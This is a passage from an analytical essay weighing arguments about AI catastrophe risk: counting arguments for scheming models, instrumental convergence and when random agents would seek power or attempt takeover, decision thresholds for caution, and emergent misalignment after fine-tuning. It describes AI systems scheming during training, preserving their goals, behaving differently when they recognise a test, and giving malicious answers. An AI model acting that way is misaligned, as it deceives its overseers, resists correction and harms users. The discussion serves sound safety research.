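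Barnett and colleagues make a similar objection, using the example of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that many goals could lead an AI to play at being nice, and that most of these would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous. Someone who listed forty motives for bringing cookies, only one of them generous, and treated them as equally likely would put the chance of generosity at 2.5 per cent, but nobody judges coworkers this way. The example shows that counting possible motives is a poor way to estimate their probability. It does not show that AI's motives will be good, since people know far more about coworkers' motives than about AI's.

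The passage about playing at being nice also combines two claims, one about what an AI wants and one about how hard it pursues it. For example, someone who likes tidy lawns is harmless unless they would do anything to get them. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that an AI's preferences can be dangerous without being alien, because a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster by pursuing selfish aims.

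### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His count is narrower because it includes only models that earn high reward in training, which excludes the many goals that would make a model perform badly.

To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could earn high reward while wanting paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and believes that playing along now will help it get them later. Many more goals could therefore lead to high reward through scheming than without it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce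 a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and gives it less weight than a looser, "hazy" version. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he argues, that does not make it ten times more likely that Bob ate Chinese food, because Bob may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise tend to produce one class of models over another, however many members each has. In the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith concedes that this version is not especially principled.

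Both versions assume that scheming would work, which Carlsmith thinks is far from obvious. He imagines spending a million years stacking bricks in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might well come out caring about bricks, or about different charities. A schemer faces the same problem, since training keeps changing it while it cooperates. Carlsmith also reports an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that once a model is scheming, any other long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, so nothing in training preserves its original goal. If the goal is likely to drift anyway, the model has less reason to scheme to protect it.

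### The same argument about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to Carlsmith in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They construct a parallel argument for the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce networks that overfit, meaning that they match their training examples but fail on new ones. According to this argument, a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything with them, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise.

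Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that get all 992 training sums right is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. So few of these functions get even half of the remaining sums right that standard high-precision software could not compute the proportion. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise. For training to find a function in that tiny group reliably, it must favour the group by a factor with more than a hundred million digits.

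Ordinary training finds networks that generalise, even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right.

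Statisticians had good reason to worry about overfitting. A textbook from 2006 points out that infinitely many polynomial curves pass through any set of points, and that nearly all of them predict new points terribly. This happens in practice when people fit an overly complicated curve to a few measurements. Reasoning from the same count is therefore reliable for one method of fitting data and very misleading for another, because the methods favour different solutions.

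### What good test results show about goals

The reply refutes any inference directly from the number of possible networks to what training will produce. A defender of counting can answer that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Training adjusts weights, and some functions may correspond to far more weight settings than others. If a million settings produce a function that generalises, and a thousand bad functions each come from a single setting, randomly chosen weights will nearly always produce the function that generalises.

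Carlsmith discusses research by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some contexts, training behaves roughly as if it drew random starting weights repeatedly until it found a network that performed as well as the trained one. If so, counting is a sound method, provided one counts settings of the weights and gives each its probability as a starting point. Nobody knows how to do that for goals, because nobody can determine a large model's goals from its weights.

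Another answer is that a schemer would also pass the tests that showed networks generalise. Those tests used new examples, but a schemer plays along whenever it thinks it is being trained or tested. The tests could also miss a wrong goal in a model that isn't scheming. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for getting gold coins, but coins are the only round gold things it ever sees. A model whose goal is to get any round gold thing will then do as well as one whose goal is to get coins, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. Success on new sums shows that training strongly favours correct answers, but it is weaker evidence about which of two goals training favours when both lead to correct answers.

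Belrose and Pope think this answer treats goals as more definite than they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used similar reasoning against Darwin's theory. He argued that a frog that snaps at flies will catch the same food as one that snaps at small black dots, so natural selection cannot have made frogs aim at flies in particular. Belrose and Pope reply that there may be no fact about which of the two a frog is aiming at. They say evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations frogs are likely to meet, and developers have the same task with AI. This makes the problem easier for familiar situations. But developers cannot safely set up a training situation in which an AI has the power to overrule them, and in that situation the difference between coins and other round gold things could matter a great deal.

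They also doubt that training will produce an AI with a separate "goal slot", whose contents could be swapped without changing anything else. They think networks learn a collection of habits suited to different contexts, because building a planner that could serve any goal would waste capacity. They imagine a hospital program that generates many possible surgical plans, rates each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest risk. If it searched through an enormous number of plans, they would expect it to choose something like cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than blackmailing the hospital. If they are right, counting long-term goals is a poor way to predict what AIs will do. The patient would still go without surgery, though, so an AI can fail in strange ways without having a coherent goal.

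Training seems to favour simple solutions, which might help schemers, since training could give a schemer the simplest of many possible goals. Carlsmith estimates that this advantage is small. Suppose concepts as complex as honesty take up 1 per cent of a model with a trillion weights, and the model has 10,000 of them. Each then uses about a millionth of the model's capacity, so a simpler goal would free very little capacity. A schemer also has to keep working out whether to defect, which uses computation that could go towards the task. Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison favours models that do not scheme. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise if training happens to produce a goal that leads to scheming early on and then gets stuck with it.

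Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in a test. This counts against scheming but cannot be decisive, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail scenario already depended partly on whether it recognised the scenario as a test.

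### Choices by an agent with random desires

People who claim that only a tiny share of goals is safe usually defend the claim with instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. It holds that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Even an AI with a goal that sounds harmless, such as calculating digits of pi, might want all the world's computers and might want to stop people from switching it off.

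An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow gives himself as an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To predict catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power. This objection is stronger for AIs that have picked up some human concerns in training than for AIs with random goals, which would have no particular reason to care about people.

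Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random, and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. For each way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W) measures how well W would satisfy her. She chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability she gives to W if she does A. To represent ignorance about her desires, he treats each D(W) as a random number and makes three assumptions. All the numbers have the same average, each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others.

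If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either one, whether the acts involve seizing resources or gardening. With more than two acts the odds can differ, but if she may care about the acts themselves as well as their results, each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being her choice, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, if Sia's desires also follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose one act leads to a single known outcome, while two others each lead to four equally likely outcomes. An average of four random numbers tends to be less extreme than a single number, so the first act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Sia has about a 40 per cent chance of choosing it and about a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the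 others.

Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. If she sees ten prizes one at a time and must either take the one in front of her or wait for the next, she will pass up the first unless it is the one she wants most. If her desires for the prizes all follow the same distribution, she has a 90 per cent chance of waiting. But Gallow shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she will often prefer it.

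In many simple decisions, the remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps them, but her new desires will lead her to take the first if she changes them. There are then three possible outcomes, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If her desires for the three outcomes follow the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is compatible with this, because he claims only that Sia is more likely to keep her desires than change them in many decisions.

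He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, if someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

Gallow's result relies heavily on the assumption that we can learn nothing about Sia's desire for one world from her desire for another, even if the two differ by a single paperclip. Hardly any goals, as people normally use the word, are like that. An agent that wants paperclips prefers worlds with more of them, and extra steel would help it in many situations. Assuming that desires have no such pattern is itself a claim about the agent, and it makes resources look less useful than they probably are.

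### When random agents prefer power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions and gets a result somewhat more favourable to instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a series of choices leading to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent cares only about the final outcome and assigns each one a utility between 0 and 1. He calls the agent random if its utilities are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the utilities are independent.

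Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. He considers four ways in which one position could give an agent more power than another. Two of them involve relabelling the outcomes, so that being able to guarantee one outcome counts as much as being able to guarantee a different one.

| A gives more power than B because | A random agent offered A or B |
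|---|---|
| A allows every lottery that B allows, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends what B allows in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A allows every lottery that B allows, and others, after relabelling | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends what B allows in every direction, after relabelling | is more likely to choose A |

Survival fits the top row, with some idealisation. A living agent can do nothing, which leads to the same outcome as if it had died, and it can also do other things. Money, energy and computing power might fit the row below, because they help with almost any aim.

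Gallow's even odds apply to single choices, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. Tarsney's agent chooses a position from which it will make further choices, and Gallow too finds a bias towards having more of those. Tarsney's agent is also indifferent to how it reaches an outcome, whereas Sia might dislike taking power.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one is certain to be satisfied in A but has an 11 in 12 chance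 in B. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1 in 9 chance in A and a 1 in 4 chance in B. Which position a random agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

Tarsney thinks his results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be worth more to an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power would be worth almost as much. But whether the agent should attempt a takeover also depends on its other options and how bad failure would be. Suppose a successful takeover would give it a utility of 1, failure 0, and cooperation with people 0.6. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If cooperation would give it only 0.05, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. The results would be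 relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to absolute power.

Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real AIs' goals will be anything like random, and that these AIs could turn out to be averse to seeking power or well aligned with human values.

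### What each side has to know about training

If Tarsney is right, a random goal could well be dangerous for an AI that was able to take over. Whether actual goals will resemble random ones still depends on k, the factor by which training favours safe goals. Suppose again that one goal in a million is safe. Catastrophe is then 95 per cent likely if k is about 53,000, and 1 per cent likely if k is about 99 million. These figures assume that every AI with a dangerous goal causes a catastrophe, which favours the pessimists. Nobody has measured k, or found a way of dividing up goals that would make it measurable. The addition example suggests that k can be enormous for a property developers can test, but it could be close to 1 for a property that makes no difference to behaviour in training.

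Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to know that training has no strong tendency of its own towards safe goals. They cannot infer this from the fact that nobody can steer training, because it could favour safe goals without being steered. Their best support is the well-understood fact that reward depends on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. This removes one reason to expect safe goals, but human writing, the starting weights, the order of training and the preference for simple solutions may still push a model towards them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress how little anyone understands about how these influences shape a model. They can reasonably say that a dangerous goal is possible, but near certainty would require a theory of training that they say nobody has.

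Belrose and Pope claim too much in the other direction when they say that, without the principle of indifference, there is very little reason left to worry about scheming. Without the principle, a count of possible goals gives no probability of scheming, high or low. To show that the probability is low, they need to know which goals a trained model will pursue in situations unlike those in training. They acknowledge major open questions about which of a model's learned patterns of behaviour will prevail in such situations, and how these patterns will affect what it does over long periods.

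Carlsmith's hazy argument requires much less knowledge, because its conclusion is only that people should take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope object that a hazy argument about overfitting would have been just as persuasive, and that experience has refuted it. But taking overfitting seriously would have been reasonable before anyone had tested large networks, and people could have changed their minds when the results came in. People can likewise give scheming real weight and revise that weight as evidence arrives, as long as they do not claim to have calculated it by counting goals.

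## Why unequal stakes can raise concern without raising the probability

Counting possible goals does not give a probability of catastrophe, but people still have to decide how careful to be. That decision depends on how much they could gain or lose as well as how likely each outcome is. When the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain, a small chance of loss can be enough reason to hold back.

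### The Challenger launch

The philosopher Huw Price begins *Big Bang, Low Bar* with a rule of ordinary safety work: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-ring seals in its booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers of such a disaster six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

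NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the chance at about 1 in 100. If NASA had launched a shuttle every day, it would have expected to lose one in about 270 years by the managers' figure, or in a little over three months by the engineers' figure. Even at a 1 in 100 risk, a launch will almost certainly go well. But the case for delaying the Challenger launch did not depend on a disaster being likely, because seven lives were at stake and waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm.

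Price was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. He argues that people who want to set the risk of catastrophe aside need to be much more certain than people who want to take it seriously, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly worrying about it. He does not claim that a catastrophe is likely.

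Challenger is an imperfect comparison for AI, as Price acknowledges. Boisjoly and his colleagues had helped design the system, and they knew which part would fail and why. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI that does not exist yet. A case that Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas better illustrates decisions made in ignorance. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Doctors can tell which mistake would be worse without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

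### How low the bar should be

A short calculation shows how the stakes set the bar. Suppose that going ahead with a powerful AI brings a gain of B if all goes well and a loss of L if it ends in catastrophe, while not going ahead brings neither. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive only if

p < B/(B + L)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent should then refuse to go ahead, even though they are 97 per cent sure that nothing terrible would happen.

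Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, each flight has roughly a one in ten million chance of one. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. By the formula, that limit is right if the loss would be about ten million times the gain. Price does not estimate the gain, so his figure takes only the loss into account.

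Ignorance matters here because it is hard to show that a risk is very low. The good behaviour of today's chatbots might persuade someone that the risk is below 50 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, developers would need much stronger evidence, which the opacity of deep learning makes hard to collect. A person who puts the risk at 5 per cent and then learns how little anyone understands about deep learning may have no reason to change the estimate. But they now have less hope that anyone will soon bring it below 1 per cent, and so more reason for caution.

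How probable a catastrophe must be to justify an action also depends on the action. A precaution that lowers the probability of catastrophe by d is worth d(B + L) to someone who is going ahead anyway. With the same stakes, removing a risk of 0.1 per cent is worth 0.1, a tenth of the gain, even though that risk is well below the threshold for refusing to build.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The chance of catastrophe is lower than 1 per cent, though, because the technology might not prove fatal. If it would prove fatal one time in ten, the risk is 0.1 per cent, which justifies substantial precautions but, at these stakes, not a halt. One commenter objects that nobody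 can do useful safety research on a technology that does not exist. If that were true, d would be zero and the research would be worth nothing, however large the stakes.

### When uncertainty about the risk changes nothing

It is tempting to think that being unsure of a probability is itself a reason for caution. In the simplest case it is not. Compare someone who is certain that the risk is 15 per cent with someone who thinks it equally likely to be 0.1 or 29.9 per cent. The second person's overall probability is

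0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 29.9 = 15 per cent

If the loss is 99, both have an expected loss of 14.85. An insurer that could cover a catastrophe should charge both the same premium.

The spread makes no difference because the loss is fixed and the decision is whether to act now. The spread can matter if the loss could vary in size, or if people could learn more before deciding.

### Damage that grows faster than severity

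Some harms more than double when their cause doubles. Suppose damage equals the square of severity. A certain severity of 2 then costs 4. An even chance of 1 or 3 has the same average severity but an average cost of

(1 + 9)/2 = 5

The bad case adds more harm than the good case removes. In general, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, a standard measure of spread. Here the variance is 1, which is the extra harm. Spread also raises the average for any other convex curve, meaning one that steepens as it rises, though not necessarily by the variance. This is called Jensen's inequality.

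Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, used this result to argue against people who cite uncertainty about warming as a reason to do less about it. They simulated how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, keeping the average at 3°C and varying only the spread. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees increased the chance of less than 2 degrees of warming from about 1 per cent to over 42 per cent, and the chance of more than 5 degrees from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent. When they set damage equal to the square of the warming, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83.

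They found a similar effect with flood defences. If people expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they have to raise their sea walls by about a metre to keep the risk of flooding the same. Half of that increase is due to uncertainty.

Weitzman (2009) went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He argued that we can learn little from experience about events far outside its range, so the probabilities we give to extreme outcomes should fall off slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. To illustrate, he assumed a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10 degrees, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20. He described these as unbelievably crude guesses.

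When a risk has a fat tail, the expected loss can depend on how large the worst loss can be. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If losses are capped at 1,024, the expected loss is 11. If they are capped at about a million, it is 21. We can't learn where the cap is from experience with small losses. In Weitzman's model, the expected value of setting aside a little more for the future becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be. He sets that limit using a figure like the value governments place on saving a life, but for civilisation or the natural world, and his results depend heavily on it.

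Damage from AI may also be convex over part of its range. Many people think that killing everyone would be much more than twice as bad as killing half, since nobody would be left to rebuild. But damage can't go beyond extinction, and near that limit uncertainty lowers expected damage instead of raising it. Suppose damage is the square of severity, up to a maximum of 16 at extinction. A certain severity of 4 causes damage of 16, whereas with an even chance of 3 or 5 the expected damage is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. Uncertainty about severity should therefore raise the concern of someone who expects moderate harm from AI, and slightly lower the concern of someone who was sure of extinction.

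### Finding out before an irreversible choice

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as whether to develop wild land. People who develop it cannot get it back if they later learn that it was worth more untouched, but people who wait can still develop it if they learn that it was not worth preserving. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. The OECD calls this quasi-option value. It arises only when people are uncertain, cannot undo the choice and can learn more before making it.

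If building an AI brings a gain of 1 or, with probability p, a loss of 99, its expected value is 1 − 100p. Not building is worth 0. If the risk is known to be exactly 15 per cent, building is worth −14, so it is better not to build. The same is true if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 29.9 per cent and the choice is now or never. But someone who could first find out which it was would build only if the risk was 0.1 per cent. They would have an even chance of an expected gain of 0.9 or nothing, so finding out first is worth 0.45, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

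Waiting may also be better for someone who was ready to build. If the risk is known to be 0.8 per cent, it is below the threshold and building is worth 0.2. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.5 per cent, the average is still 0.8 per cent, but finding out first is again worth 0.45.

| Risk of catastrophe | Best choice without learning | Finding out first, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
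| 15% for certain | Don't build: 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% or 29.9%, even chances | Don't build: 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.8% for certain | Build: 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% or 1.5%, even chances | Build: 0.2 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, uncertainty alone changes the decision from building to waiting, as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.25. This is the clearest case of ignorance justifying caution without changing the probability.

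The argument has two weak points when people apply it to AI. One is that the research has to be very reliable. Suppose that, in the case of 0.1 or 29.9 per cent, a test gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. After a verdict of "low risk", the chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 29.9 ≈ 3.1 per cent

which is still above the 1 per cent threshold. A careful developer would refuse to build whatever the verdict, so the test is worth nothing. It has some value only if it is right more than about 97 per cent of the time, and nobody can yet claim that for a test of a model that may recognise when people are testing it.

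The other is that people may learn very little by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But developers learn much of what they know about AI by building and releasing it, as Barnett and colleagues emphasise. If people learned nothing by waiting, the 0.45 would vanish. If they could learn only by building, the best plan might be to build in small, reversible steps, provided the dangerous faults showed up in those steps.

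### What delay costs

All these calculations treat not building as worth zero, which Cowen would reject, since he thinks the old stability is ending anyway. If holding back costs D, the threshold becomes

p < (B + D)/(B + L)

Suppose going ahead gains 1 if all goes well and loses 99 if it causes a catastrophe. If holding back loses nothing, going ahead is better only when the probability of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. If holding back loses 4, that threshold rises to 5 per cent. If holding back would be as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold is 100 per cent, and any risk short of certainty is worth taking.

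Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes close to that position by counting the deaths that superintelligent AI might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age's death rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it then lengthens the average life if

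(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

that is, if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

This is the threshold formula with different stakes. Success would give each person 1,360 extra years and failure would take away 40, and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is 97 per cent. Someone who prefers a 1 per cent threshold can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and dispute only what counts as a gain or a loss. If success brought only 20 extra years, for example, the threshold would be 33 per cent. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, so most do not value all years equally. If they valued a lifespan by the square root of its length, the threshold would fall from 97 to 83 per cent.

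Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. Write p₀ for the risk today, r for the rate at which safety work lowers it, m₀ for the present yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ for the later rate of 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Put simply, it pays to wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the year adds to people's risk of dying from something else, which is about 2 percentage points. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

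| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. If people find that waiting is useless in Arrow and Fisher's kind of problem, they can still leave the land alone. In Bostrom's, they should usually launch at once, because everyone will die of other causes if they never launch.

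He expects safety work to go fastest in the first months after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly there. The plan depends on people being able to contain and test such a system. In one of his models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, one pass would raise the probability that the system is the safer one only from 50 to 53 per cent. The model also leaves out systems that behave better when they recognise a test.

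The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. Suppose extinction would also take away 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and that future people would gain nothing from superintelligence. The threshold would then be 1,360/101,400, or about 1.3 per cent. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his models do not support any policy on their own. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argues that society should not base its decisions on existing people's interests alone. The reply is that governments usually consider even less, since they give little weight to foreigners or to people not yet conceived. That may describe governments accurately, but it does not show that they are right.

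People now alive also care about more than how long they live. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds that paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and, by Bostrom's reckoning, older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger people do.

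Different people can therefore face different thresholds for the same machine. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He concludes, worryingly, that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk, because such people might launch a safer system sooner.

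Delay can also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI work to less careful developers or into the military. Better hardware could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterward. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He calls such outcomes quite plausible but does not estimate their probabilities. They belong in D, and a government considering a pause would have to judge how large they are for that particular pause.

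### When precaution forbids every option

As Lewandowsky and colleagues summarise it, the precautionary principle is that if an activity might cause harm and nobody knows how much, people should act to avoid the harm. *Taking AI risks seriously*, by the blogger iamgrootel, applies a strong version to AI, in which people who warn of a catastrophe need only show that it is plausible, while people who think AI is safe must prove that it is.

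The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a principle of this kind can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Lewandowsky and colleagues report a similar criticism that if cutting carbon emissions means building more nuclear power stations, which carry their own risks, people cannot use the principle to decide which risk to accept. Likewise, nobody can prove either that building AI is safe or that a long pause is.

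The threshold calculation avoids this problem because it compares the options. Leaving the gains aside, suppose building has a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 99 and a pause has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 10. The strong principle rules out both. The expected loss is 4.95 for building and 2 for the pause, so the pause is better. If the pause had a 60 per cent chance of a loss of 10, its expected loss would be 6 and building would be better.

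One general advantage of caution is that people can usually end a pause but cannot undo an extinction. This is a reason to favour a pause when the figures are close or nobody trusts them. It is not decisive, because a pause could become permanent and deaths during it are also irreversible.

Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that researchers should prefer rejecting an alignment method that would have worked to trusting one that will fail, because the first mistake causes a delay and the second could be fatal. He applies this to the question of whether to assume that advanced AI will have a mind. Caution favours methods that do not rely on a mind, since they could work whether or not AI has one. But Worley thinks those methods are unlikely to succeed at all, so he recommends the riskier assumption that AI will have a mind. Preferring the less harmful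 mistake therefore makes sense only if the cautious choice leaves researchers with a method that might work.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

As L grows, B/(B + L) shrinks towards zero, so a large enough threat seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens to use magic to cause a loss of a quadrillion units if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he can and will do this. The expected loss is then 1,000 units, so the victim should hand over anything worth less than that. However unlikely the victim finds the threat, the stranger can make up for it by threatening a larger loss.

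Price imagines NASA's officials making the same complaint by asking whether the engineers ever wanted them to launch. He grants that this is a reasonable point, but replies that people have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The mugger has no expertise, whereas many leading AI scientists are worried about AI. Price also thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

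Another reply to the mugger is that the victim has no more reason to think refusing to pay will cause the loss than to think paying will, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is harder to apply to AI, because there are specific reasons to think that losing control of a powerful system would be bad. The victim can also put an upper limit on losses, as Weitzman does, so that the mugger cannot keep raising the stakes.

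Price's reply works for anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent and sets the limit at around 1 per cent. It fits less well with his own limit of one in ten million. If a report gives a risk of one in a billion, a careful reader may still have to put it at about one in a million to allow for model error. That is ten times Price's limit, so even a very good safety argument would fail his test. With a limit that low, the objection that people could never launch anything becomes serious.

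## What existing systems and expert disagreement show

People need an estimate of the risk to apply any threshold for caution, and existing AI systems provide some evidence for that estimate. Their builders' ignorance has already led to harmful surprises, but not all of these surprises support the pessimists.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary of the version that Nature published in January 2026. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named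 emergent misalignment. It suggested to a user who had had enough of their husband that they have him killed, and some of its philosophical thoughts were about AI enslaving humans. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 per cent, against 0 per cent for the original model.

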